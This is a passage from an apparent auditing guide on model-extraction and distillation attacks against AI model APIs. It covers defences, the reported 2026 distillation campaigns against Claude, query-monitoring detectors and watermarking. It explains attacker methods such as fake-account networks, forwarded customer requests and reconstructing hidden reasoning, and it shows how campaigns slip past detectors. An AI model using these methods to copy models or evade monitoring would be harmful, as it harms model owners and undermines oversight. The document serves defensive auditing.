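The auditor first has to define the attacker. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) proposes three settings for this: a query budget, a data budget and an interface profile. The data budget is the number of different prompts the attacker has, which matters because writing a good prompt takes more effort than repeating one. The interface profile describes what a customer can send, what the provider does to the answer before returning it, and what the customer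 receives.

In the lender's case, inventing applicants is easy, but inventing realistic ones requires some knowledge of who applies for loans. A rival lender has that knowledge and a hobbyist doesn't, so the auditor should record which kind of attacker the test assumes. The interface profile would include how many decimal places the API returns and whether it accepts applications with blank fields. When Tramèr and colleagues copied a decision tree trained on tax data, being able to leave fields blank cut the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609.

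A sensible query budget depends on what the attacker could do instead. Libon and colleagues suggest comparing it with the cost of training a similar model from scratch. A rival lender might pay nearly as much as it would cost to build its own loan history, so 50,000 queries is a modest assumption. Testing several budgets, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 queries, is better because the owner can then see whether limiting queries would make any difference.

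Next, the testers must try hard to train a good copy. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier tests measured the copy immediately after distillation. A capable attacker would probably continue with reinforcement learning, in which the copy attempts many problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. In the paper's experiments, distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone. A test that stops after distillation will therefore make the copy look worse than a real attacker's.

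The testers should also train a control, a second model built with the same effort but without the target's answers. For the lender, the control might learn from public loan data. If the copy predicts defaults correctly 88 percent of the time and the control 86 percent, the API's answers added only two percentage points of accuracy, so they gave away very little.

The testers then measure the copy's performance on inputs it did not see in training, since otherwise it could score well by memorising. Besides fidelity to the original, they measure task accuracy, which in the lender's case is how often the copy correctly predicts whether an applicant will default. Two models that each make the right yes-or-no decision 90 percent of the time could disagree on 20 percent of applicants, if they make their mistakes on different people. A rival that wants a working product needs accuracy, while a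 fraudster looking for the lie that will get a loan approved needs fidelity.

Fidelity is harder to measure for language models, because two answers can use different words and mean the same thing. If a problem has a final answer, testers can compare that, but otherwise they need people or another model to judge whether the responses match. Jiang's judge was the model from which the student was built, and Jiang acknowledges that it may be biased towards related models.

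Finally, the auditor compares the cost of the copy with the cost of building the original. In an invented example, 50,000 queries at two cents each cost $1,000, and three weeks of an analyst's time costs $9,000. If the lender spent $2 million building the model, mostly through loans that went bad, the $10,000 copy cost half a percent of that. Libon and colleagues count only queries and prompts and treat the attacker's computing as free. That makes sense for comparing defences, because the provider can't control the attacker's computing. But the auditor's total should include it, especially if the attacker uses reinforcement learning, which needs a lot of computing.

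A successful test leaves the auditor with a working copy of the client's model. That copy belongs in the same inventory as every other copy until someone deletes it. Carlini and colleagues deleted everything they extracted after OpenAI confirmed the results.

### When 97 percent is misleading

A single fidelity figure can hide a great deal. Here is an invented test of the lender's model on 10,000 applicants, 500 of them self-employed:

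| Applicants | Number | Same decision from the copy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 9,500 | 9,405 | 99% |
| Self-employed | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,705 | 97% |

The overall figure is 97 percent because nearly everyone in the test is an employee. On yes-or-no decisions, 60 percent is not much better than chance, so the copy has learned almost nothing about the self-employed. If most of the lender's advantage lies in judging such applicants, the attacker has failed to get the valuable part and the audit report overstates the loss. The report can also understate the loss, because an attacker who cares only about the self-employed could use every query on them and end up with a copy that has poor fidelity overall but is very accurate for that group.

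The auditor should agree with the owner on which groups of applicants matter and test enough people in each. A random sample of 200 applicants would include about ten self-employed people, which is too few to tell a fidelity of 60 percent from one of 85 percent. Reporting the fidelity of a trivial copy also helps. If the lender approves 90 percent of applicants, a copy that approves everybody has a fidelity of 90 percent.

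Real experiments show the same effect. Tramèr and colleagues measured how often copies agreed with the original models, both on realistic inputs and on random ones spread evenly over everything the model would accept. One copy of a small neural network agreed with the original on 98.2 percent of realistic inputs and 94.3 percent of random ones. A copy of a spam filter agreed on 100 percent of random inputs but only 87.2 percent of realistic emails, so a test on random inputs alone would have made it look perfect.

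### Returning coarser scores

The owner can make the answers less useful to a copier, but this usually makes them less useful to customers too, so the auditor has to measure both effects. For a scoring model, the simplest defence is to round the probabilities. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the equation-solving attacks that Tramèr and colleagues tried. Rounding to two or three weakened the attacks, but they still worked much better than attacks that used no probabilities.

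In the two-feature example, rounding to two places turns the three answers into 0.27, 0.50 and 0.18, and the attacker calculates weights of 0.995 and −0.522 instead of the true 1 and −0.5. A few more queries would reduce the error. The effect of rounding also depends on the type of model. Rounding to three or four places badly damaged the attack on some decision trees but did not hinder the attack on trees that predict a number, such as a price, because the prediction itself reveals the path through the tree.

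Returning only "approve" or "decline" protects the model better. Tramèr and colleagues then needed about 50 times as many queries for simple yes-or-no models and 100 times as many for models with several possible answers. For the lender's twenty features, that means roughly 1,050 queries instead of 21. A comparison website may send that many in a morning, so the defence does little without a limit on queries or monitoring that detects them. It also affects honest customers, because a website that gets only a yes or no can't rank offers by risk. A handful of risk bands might be a reasonable compromise, and the auditor can rerun the extraction test on the bands before the lender adopts them.

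### Hiding the reasoning and degrading the answers

Jiang tested nine defences for language models, using the same teacher and student throughout. The table gives percentages for the strongest version of each type. The customer columns show the scores of the teacher's own answers after the defence altered them, calculated from the losses Jiang reports.

| Defence | Copy, maths | Copy, coding | Customers, maths | Customers, coding |
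|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 | 98.8 |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 | 87.2 |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 | 97.6 |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 | 98.8 |
| Working removed, final answer only | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 | 91.5 |

In maths, all of these defences hurt paying customers more than they hurt the copy. With 500 problems, differences of two or three points may well be chance, so paraphrasing probably neither helped nor hurt the copy, though it did break some of the customers' code. Jiang's attacker used the simplest possible method, asking each question once and training on every answer. An attacker who discarded the wrong answers would presumably do better.

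Removing the working was the only defence with a large effect, but the experiment may exaggerate both the protection and the harm to customers. The customers' score fell from 78.4 to 12.6 percent, even though deleting the working after the model has finished shouldn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. The deletion software may have removed many of the answers too, in which case the student trained on damaged material.

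Commercial providers use a milder version, in which the model reasons privately, then gives the customer a full answer and a summary of its reasoning. Customers see less of how the model reached its answer, but Javaheri and colleagues note that summaries also help keep memorised passwords and access keys from leaking.

Summaries of a model's reasoning look like weak protection against copying. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained models to write plausible reasoning from a target's answers and, where available, its summaries. Student models improved substantially when they learned from this invented reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues got a similar result with an ordinary small model, without training it for the job. In their test on open models, students trained on reconstructed reasoning did worse immediately after distillation than students trained on the real traces, but the gap essentially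 disappeared after reinforcement learning. They found much the same with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, where they could compare against the full traces. Their students had at most three billion parameters and they tested only maths, so the finding may not apply to the largest models or to other kinds of work. Still, an auditor shouldn't count hidden reasoning as protection without trying to reconstruct it.

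Some providers have their models refuse all questions on a subject. Javaheri and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that blocking cybersecurity questions in Claude Fable 5 stopped a rival's attempt to copy the model's skills in that field. The block also prevents honest security staff from using the model for those questions, which may be acceptable for one dangerous subject but not for a product's main purpose.

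### Answers designed to spoil a copy

A more ambitious idea is to produce answers that people can use but that make a bad teacher. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this while the model is choosing each token. The owner takes a small model as a proxy for the attacker's student, and makes a second version of it by nudging the weights very slightly in the direction that makes it worse at, say, maths. For each possible next token, the method compares the two versions:

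Δ = (log p_worse − log p_proxy) / ε

Here p_worse and p_proxy are the probabilities that the two versions give the token, and ε is the size of the nudge. A positive Δ means that the worse version likes the token more, so a student that learns to produce it should drift in the same bad direction. The teacher then picks its next token with a probability proportional to

exp(log p_teacher / τ + λΔ)

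where τ controls how random the choice is and λ sets the strength of the defence. If λ is zero, the model behaves normally. If λ is small, the defence mostly changes choices where the teacher had several good options anyway. Each token needs two extra runs of the proxy, which adds to the cost of serving every customer.

In the original experiments on school maths problems, the teacher could still get 70 percent right while its students ended up worse than if they had never trained on its answers. Making the teacher more random harmed the students as much only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 percent. The method is better than added randomness, but the teacher still loses a lot of accuracy. Libon and colleagues put the loss at 20 percent for a drop of about 40 percent in the student's accuracy. Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10 percent loss would probably be too much for a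 commercial product.

Customers also lose more than accuracy. *Hiding in Plain Sight* found that the method often made the model's reasoning ungrammatical, inserted nonsense into it and caused it to loop. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows reasoning that switches into another language in response to an English question, sometimes before a correct final answer. A test that checks only final answers would miss these problems, so somebody should read a sample of the reasoning.

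The protection also weakens when the attacker works around it. Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same models and 5,231 maths questions. Deleting the repetitive passages, which takes no extra queries, made the answers worth training on again at every tested strength that left the teacher useful. With twice as many queries, the students recovered almost completely at the three weakest settings. If the API let customers supply just the first word of the answer, students recovered almost completely at all five strengths, given enough queries. An attacker might need extra queries to replace wrong answers, but so would an honest customer, so it is hard to set a query limit that stops the attacker without also restricting the customer.

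Other tests had similar results. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) found that defences protected much less than the usual tests suggested when the student gave more weight to the most useful examples. Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning almost closed the gap between students of defended and undefended teachers, even when the defence had reduced the teacher's accuracy by 30 percent. The harm to the student lasted only at a setting that reduced the teacher's accuracy by 86 percent, which left little worth stealing.

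A newer approach leaves the teacher unchanged and rewrites its reasoning afterwards. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* reports that this works against students with up to 32 billion parameters without affecting the accuracy of the teacher's answers. However, Libon and colleagues list it among the defences that researchers have tested only against an attacker who asks each question once and doesn't clean up the replies, and antidistillation sampling also looked effective against that attacker.

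### Why nobody can name a pass mark

An auditor can often give a plain answer about access controls, such as whether a former contractor can still log in. Extraction resistance is a matter of how much effort an attack takes, which depends on the attacker the auditor assumes. In experiments by Libon and colleagues, changing the query budget alone reduced a 40 percent loss for the student to a few percent. A consultancy could make almost any model pass by choosing a weak attacker, and the client might never notice. Libon and colleagues warn that such a result can be worse than having no defence, because the owner stops looking for a better one.

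How accurate a copy must be to cause harm also depends on who uses it, so no industry-wide figure could suit both a rival lender and a fraudster. The lender may have no use for a copy that is wrong about one applicant in ten. The fraudster can use a less accurate one. Tramèr and colleagues cite research in which a copy that agreed with the original only about 80 percent of the time was good enough to find inputs that fooled the original.

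A failed attempt is also weaker evidence than a successful one. If the testers build a good copy for $10,000, the lender knows that someone can copy the model for that much or less. If they fail, the lender knows only that this team failed with this budget. Research in the past two years has mostly produced better attacks on defences that had passed earlier tests.

The owner can still set its own pass mark, as long as it does so before the test. For example, a lender could require that nobody with ordinary customer access and $50,000 to spend can build a copy that predicts defaults more than two percentage points better than the control, either overall or among the self-employed. An auditor can test that and report a clear result. The result applies only to the API as it was on the day of the test, so someone has to repeat the test if the lender later adds a decimal place to the API's answers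 or starts accepting incomplete applications.

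## Would the monitoring notice an extraction campaign, and could the owner prove it afterwards?

The best public evidence about monitoring comes from AI developers that caught someone copying their models. This evidence is one-sided because developers can't report campaigns they didn't notice. But it shows how real attackers behave and what traces they leave, which an auditor needs to know to design a fair test of the owner's query-pattern monitoring.

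### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of training their models on answers from its own model, Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges (queries and their answers) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek used its smaller, well-aimed campaign to have Claude grade work against set criteria and write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

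Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

It is easier to link accounts to each other than to identify who runs them. Anthropic relied on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. It compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with that company's public product plans. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and when it released a new model, it saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to that model within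 24 hours.

Later campaigns were larger. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put the count for Alibaba at more than 151 million between May and July. According to Anthropic, Moonshot meanwhile silently forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's replies as its own model's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

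Three US agencies backed the charges the same month, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation (2026). The agencies named six companies, described distillation as the core of their development strategy, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They made three recommendations to American developers:

- Detect unusual prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, including heavy use of cheap subscriptions.
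- Subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers.
- Share information with other developers, cloud platforms and the resellers that offer many models through one API.

The second recommendation depends on a kind of defence that, in tests by Jiang, mostly gave limited protection.

China rejects the accusations. In May, Uren (2026) reported in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that China's embassy in Washington had called an earlier White House version of them "pure slander". One can also reasonably argue that distillation is an ordinary technique. Anthropic says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models, but it objects to the lack of permission and the fake accounts. SCSP, a US think tank with little sympathy for the Chinese companies, cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that the published counts are the developers' allegations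 and that nobody has independently verified them. It adds that a narrowing gap in test scores can't show how much of a rival's progress came from distillation rather than its own engineering.

Anthropic also has an interest here, since its February post uses the campaigns to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. The agencies' account has at least one muddled detail. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. These problems don't cast doubt on what the campaigns show about method, because the developer can see the traffic directly. Claims about who sent it and why deserve more caution.

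### Why limits on single accounts fail

Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts come to about 670 each for the whole campaign. A keen programmer could send that many in a few weeks. Averages hide some busier accounts, but the later campaigns give a similar picture:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, spring 2026 | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 days | about 26 |
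| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 day | about 850 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | about 6 |

A limit of 500 queries a day would have caught Alibaba's busiest day but missed the other three. A limit of five would have caught all four, but it would also have flagged nearly every paying customer.

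Limits still force the attacker to open more accounts, and how hard that is depends on who the customers are. If the lender allows each customer 1,000 applicants a month, a rival that wants 50,000 scores in a month needs fifty accounts. Someone buying access to a chatbot can open that many with disposable email addresses and stolen cards. At the lender, every account requires a signed contract with a car dealer or a comparison website, and the sales team would notice fifty new dealers in a month. An owner with a few hundred business customers will probably get more protection from checking who they are than from any statistical detector.

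### What links the accounts

A provider with millions of customers has to look for accounts that resemble each other, and repeated wording is the easiest sign to find. Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning. Anthropic's February post gives a less obvious example, a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete and transparent reasoning. Any analyst might send that prompt once, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill, are suspicious.

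Payment details and timing can link accounts whose prompts look different. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, which suggests that a program was dividing the work among them. The agencies suggest comparing each account's use with its subscription, because some companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also suggest watching for new accounts that run at their maximum from the first day, since ordinary users tend to start with lighter use.

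Each of these signs has an innocent explanation. A company may pay for two hundred employees with one card, and thousands of strangers will send the same prompt if they use a popular template. The signs are more convincing together, so an auditor should check whether the owner's systems can combine them. Often the payment records belong to finance, the network logs to security and the prompts to the product team, and nobody can search all three.

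The lender has some signs of extraction that a chatbot provider lacks. Some applicants from a real comparison website eventually take out a loan, but none of fifty thousand invented applicants would. The lender may already record which applicants take out loans and use that information only to pay commissions. Checking a sample of applicants against credit records would also show that most of the invented ones don't exist.

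When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a network of accounts and act against all of them at once, but the attacker keeps collecting answers during the investigation.

Anthropic now responds to extraction attacks faster, by its own account. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reported that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. Anthropic now sets tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, and it no longer lets new API accounts edit the earlier part of a conversation, a technique attackers had used to draw out hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that early evidence suggests a fall of around 90 to 99 percent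 in the data that distillers harvest. Monitoring explains only part of that fall, since the company changed what its API returns at the same time. The figure also presumably covers only the distillers Anthropic knows about.

These measures cost Anthropic money. 许 reports that it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Because distillers are large paying customers, an auditor should find out who at the audited company can suspend a big account on suspicion, and whether that person's bonus depends on sales.

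### Detecting a campaign from its queries

If the attacker hides the links in payment and network data, the owner has only the queries to go on. An early detector called PRADA, which Juuti, Szyller and colleagues described in *PRADA* (2019), shows the basic idea. The extraction attacks of the time made new queries by altering old ones in regular steps, so the distances between queries formed an unnatural pattern. For each customer, PRADA does the following:

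1. It sorts the customer's queries by the answer the model gave. At the lender, that means approvals in one group and refusals in the other.
2. It measures how far each new query is from the most similar earlier one in its group.
3. It collects these distances and discards extreme values.
4. It tests whether the remaining distances follow a bell curve, as they roughly do for honest customers. The Shapiro–Wilk test gives a score close to 1 if they do and a lower score if they don't.
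5. It raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold that the owner chose in advance.

Real applicants differ from each other by varying amounts. If a rival raises an invented applicant's income by $1,000 at a time, most of the distances between queries will be identical, which lowers the score PRADA uses to detect extraction. Juuti and colleagues reported that PRADA caught every earlier extraction attack they tried, with no false alarms. But it checks each customer separately, and an attacker who sends realistic queries avoids the pattern it detects.

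Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, look at a batch of traffic instead, whoever sent it. They use software that turns each query into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that they can measure how similar any two queries are. They then compare the new batch with past honest traffic:

difference = (average similarity within the new batch) + (average similarity within the old traffic) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

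If the new batch is ordinary, all three averages are about the same, say 0.4, and the difference is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0. If it contains many queries on one subject, the similarity within the batch might rise to 0.5 while the other averages stay at 0.4, and the difference becomes 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0.1. The detector compares this number with the differences it found between batches of honest traffic, so the owner doesn't need examples of attacks to set the threshold.

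In batches of 1,500 queries, the detector caught 59 percent of attacks when 5 percent of the queries were hostile, 93.7 percent when 10 percent were, and all of them when 25 percent or more were. It raised false alarms on 0.3 percent of honest batches. A version of PRADA adapted to the same data caught 18.9 percent of attacks at the 5 percent level and raised false alarms 7.3 percent of the time.

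Those results came from a fixed collection of honest queries, but real customers change their habits. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, applied the same kind of comparison to real chatbot conversations, week by week. The comparison gave false alarms in 11.6 percent of weeks, although the threshold was meant to allow 1 percent. Before accepting a supplier's false-alarm rate, an auditor should ask whether it was measured on later traffic than that used to set the threshold.

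Khilar's own detector compares each account's mix of subjects with the previous month's traffic and looks for groups of accounts that differ from it in the same way. One can picture each difference as an arrow whose direction shows which subjects the account favours and whose length shows how strongly. The detector ignores length and compares only direction. If an attacker mixes in ordinary queries, each arrow becomes shorter but keeps its direction.

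Khilar developed the method on earlier data, then ran it once on 17 weeks of data not used in its design. It caught simple campaigns spread over fifty accounts every time, and campaigns diluted with ordinary queries 50 to 96 percent of the time. It raised false alarms in at most about 2 percent of weeks. Khilar also published every prediction made before the experiments, including the 74 out of 184 that were wrong, which is a good reason to take the successes seriously.

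The failures matter more to an auditor:

- **Scale.** The hostile accounts made up at least 14 percent of the accounts in these tests. At 2.5 percent or below, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms under control. Fifty accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05 percent.
- **A slow start.** A detector that learns from recent traffic will come to treat a campaign as normal if the campaign grows gradually. Detection of a simple campaign fell from 98 to 32 percent for the best detector and almost to nothing for the others. The owner should keep an old, frozen sample of traffic for comparison.
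- **Innocent lookalikes.** An honest team testing the model on a set of maths problems from ten accounts set off the best detector every time. The detector notices that accounts have turned to the same subject together, and customers do that for many reasons.

### Campaigns that look exactly like customers

Forwarded requests, like those Moonshot sent to Claude, are the hardest case because real people wrote them. Khilar gives a simple limit on how often monitoring can catch a campaign that behaves exactly like an honest group of customers. Any detection rule will flag the two at the same rate. If the honest group turns up in 20 percent of weeks and the owner will tolerate a false alarm in 1 percent of weeks, the chance of catching the campaign in a given week can't exceed 5 percent, however good the statistics are. Forwarded traffic might still differ from ordinary traffic, for example if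 one account carries parts of many people's conversations, but Khilar didn't test that.

*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) proves a more general result about defences that only watch the pattern of queries. For models that a decision tree of manageable size can represent, no such defence can run in a reasonable time, leave honest customers alone and also stop every extraction attack. The attacker in the proof hides the real questions inside queries that look random, then uses a secret to decode the answers.

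The proof assumes that it is very hard to recover a hidden string of bits from many equations about it when some of the equations are wrong. Cryptographers call this problem learning parity with noise and widely believe it is hard, but nobody has proved it. The proof also requires the owner to accept honest customers whose queries look random. Real loan applications don't look random, because income, debts and age are related, so the lender could refuse random-looking applicants without losing any business. The result also doesn't cover defences that check identities, payments or whether an applicant exists. For an auditor, the result is mainly a reason to distrust any supplier who promises that watching queries will catch every copier.

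### Running a simulated campaign

The direct way to test monitoring is to run an extraction campaign. The auditor and the owner agree on the details in writing, and only a few senior people know the starting date. The staff who handle alarms don't know about the test, since they would otherwise watch more closely than usual. The auditor uses accounts set up for the test, without stolen cards or real people's identities. If a cloud provider or payment company might react, someone there needs to know too.

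The plan can describe the attacker using the same three settings as the extraction test, taken from Libon and colleagues. The monitoring test also needs details such as how many accounts the attacker has, how similar they look and how fast they send queries. Several campaigns of increasing subtlety are better than one, since a single noisy account tests little more than the rate limit. It also helps to include an innocent account that behaves similarly, such as one used by a customer's team to compare several suppliers' models on the same test cases. If the owner's staff suspend that account as well, the monitoring can detect unusual traffic but can't distinguish extraction from legitimate use.

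Here are invented results for the lender, with 50,000 applicants in each campaign:

| Simulated campaign | First alarm | Scores obtained by then | Access suspended | Scores obtained by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 account, 50,000 a day | 20 minutes | 700 | 2 hours | 4,200 |
| 10 accounts, 500 a day each | Day 4 | 20,000 | Day 9 | 45,000 |
| 50 accounts, 20 a day each | Never | 50,000 | Never | 50,000 |

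In the second campaign, the alarm worked but nobody acted on it for five days, and the attacker got most of the data in that time. A report that gave only the time to the first alarm would not show this delay. Giving someone on duty the authority to suspend an account might solve the problem, but buying a better detector wouldn't.

An auditor can estimate the damage done before an alarm goes off by training a copy on the answers the campaign had collected by then. Khilar did this with a small language model that initially scored 3.5 percent on school maths problems. Training on 10,000 answers raised its score by 15.9 percentage points. The detectors caught the simplest campaign in its first week, after 1,640 queries, but by then the copy had gained 8.8 points, more than half of that improvement. A stricter alarm, designed to have only a 1 percent chance of ever giving a false alarm, took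 three weeks, by which time the copy had gained 12.7 points. The early answers are often the most valuable, so much of the damage can be done even when a campaign is caught early.

Monitoring can't catch the extraction of some models in time. Twenty-one queries are enough to solve the lender's model, and no monitoring would notice them among a dealer's ordinary requests, so the lender has to fix this weakness in the API.

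A handful of campaigns also can't establish a detection rate. If the monitoring catches ten out of ten, the true rate could still be as low as about 74 percent, because a system with that rate would catch ten in a row about one time in twenty. Measuring the false alarm rate takes a long test for the same reason. Khilar saw no false alarms in 960 samples of traffic, but the samples came from only 24 weeks and traffic within a week is similar, so Khilar concluded only that the true rate was below about 12 percent. If the owner has kept several months of traffic, the auditor can run the detector on that instead of waiting for new alarms.

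### Why most flags are wrong

Even a good detector will mostly flag innocent customers if copiers are rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to a copier, and its detector catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It will flag 95 of the copier's accounts and 9,999 honest ones, so only 0.94 percent of its flags will be correct.

The false-alarm rate makes far more difference here than the detection rate:

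| False-alarm rate | Bad accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Catching all 100 bad accounts instead of 95 would raise the share in the top row only from 0.94 to 0.99 percent. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing all 10,094 would take one person about 1,700 hours, most of a working year. Staff will probably stop reading the flags carefully long before they finish.

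A second check helps if it relies on different evidence. Suppose the provider compares the payment details of the flagged accounts, and this check still flags 90 percent of the bad accounts but only 1 percent of the honest ones. About 86 bad accounts and 100 honest ones remain, so nearly half the flags are now right. This calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated. If both tend to wrongly flag companies with many employees, the second will clear far fewer honest accounts.

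A false-alarm rate also needs a unit. 许 reports a rate below 0.1 percent for the classifier Anthropic uses to block attempts to extract reasoning. If a rate of 0.1 percent applies to each request and errors are independent, an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests has a 63 percent chance of at least one wrongful block. That risk may be tolerable if a false alarm only blocks one request, but it would be far too high if a false alarm closed the customer's account. A buyer therefore needs to know whether the rate in a proposal is per request, per account or per week.

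Since most flags are wrong, the response to a single flag should be mild. Anthropic can require a suspicious user to verify their identity and bans those who fail. Verification takes an honest customer a few minutes but is much harder for a network of fake accounts. The lender can check flags more easily because it has only 200 customers. If one of them is copying the model, the same detector will flag that customer and about two others, and the lender can phone all three.

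### Proving it after the theft

If the monitoring misses a campaign and a rival later offers a suspiciously similar model, the owner can check that model for a watermark or a fingerprint. A watermark is a faint pattern that the owner puts into a model's outputs, in the hope that a copy trained on them will pick it up. A fingerprint is a distinctive response that identifies the model itself, whether the owner trained it in or the model already had it.

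Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described a common watermark for text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model chooses each token, a secret key and the previous token divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The model then slightly favours green tokens. A reader sees nothing odd, but anyone with the key can count them. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, the test for a text of T tokens with g green ones is

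z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If half the vocabulary is green, 1,000 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 500 green tokens. A text with 600 has a z-score of 6.3. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest accusing someone only when the z-score exceeds 4, which happens by chance in about 3 out of 100,000 unmarked texts.

A copy trained on marked text may inherit a weaker preference for green tokens. Suppose 52 percent of its tokens are green. In 1,000 tokens, z is only 1.3, which could easily be chance, but in 10,000 tokens it reaches 4. The owner can therefore make up for a faint mark by collecting more text from the suspect. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues detected such traces with a false-positive probability below 1 in 100,000 when as little as 5 percent of the copy's training text carried the watermark. That result required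 access to the suspect's weights, so a rival that offers only an API would be harder to test.

Inherited watermarks don't reliably survive further training. Gu, Li and colleagues found in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2024) that a model which had learned a watermark lost it after more training on ordinary text. Most companies would do such training anyway, without meaning to hide anything. Pan, Liu and colleagues showed in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) that an attacker could also remove the watermark deliberately and keep the copied ability. A negative test therefore doesn't rule out copying, though a positive one is good evidence of it.

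Scoring models need a different kind of watermark because they produce no text. In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2021), Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models to give peculiar answers to a few secret inputs. The models used the same internal features for these inputs as for normal ones, so a copy tends to learn the peculiar answers along with the normal ones. The researchers could then claim ownership of a copy with 95 percent confidence after fewer than 100 queries, and the watermark lowered accuracy by an average of 0.81 percentage points. But 95 percent confidence is weak support for an accusation, because a lender that tested twenty innocent rivals at that level should expect to accuse one of them. In *How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* (2022), Lukas and colleagues tested watermarks for image models against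 a large set of removal methods and found that none of the watermarks was robust in practice.

The lender might do better to use quirks its model already has, since this doesn't reduce accuracy or require strange answers to real applicants. In a hypothetical example, it picks 100 applicants on whom its model disagrees with most other credit models. Five independently built models each match its decision on 8 to 15 of them, while the suspected copy matches on 70. The comparison with independent models is essential because models trained on similar loans will share many decisions even when neither is a copy. A high agreement rate on ordinary applicants proves only that both models are competent.

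If a thief takes the weight file, the owner can check for a fingerprint trained into the model. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained 11 models to answer a secret phrase with a fixed text. The models still gave this answer after the lighter forms of further training, which adjust only a small part of the model. A secret phrase is much less useful against distillation, because the attacker never sends it and so never collects the answer.

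An auditor can test all this with little extra work, since the extraction test has already produced a copy and a control. The mark should show up in the copy and not in the control. The auditor then trains the copy further on ordinary data and checks whether the mark is still there. Several controls are better than one, because with a single control the auditor can't reliably detect even a 10 percent false-positive rate.

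Before any dispute, the owner should deposit a dated copy of the secret key or the list of test inputs with an independent party. Otherwise the rival can argue that the owner searched for coincidences afterwards. The owner also needs a lawful way to query the suspect model, and may never get one if a rival lender uses the copy only inside its own business.

Even a perfect match shows only that the suspect learned from the owner's answers, not who collected them. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had collected them from people using third-party services. To connect a marked copy with a particular customer, the owner needs the query logs, the payment records and the contract, and many companies delete the logs after a few months. The auditor should compare how long the owner keeps its logs with how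 long a rival would need to train a model and bring it to market.

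## How is an audit scoped and priced?

The statement of work is the contract document that sets what an auditor will test, how, for how long and at what price. Consultancies mostly charge by the day, and few clients would pay for every test on every copy of every model, so somebody has to decide what to leave out. A client who signs the consultancy's standard terms can easily make those decisions without noticing.

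### The target and the attacker

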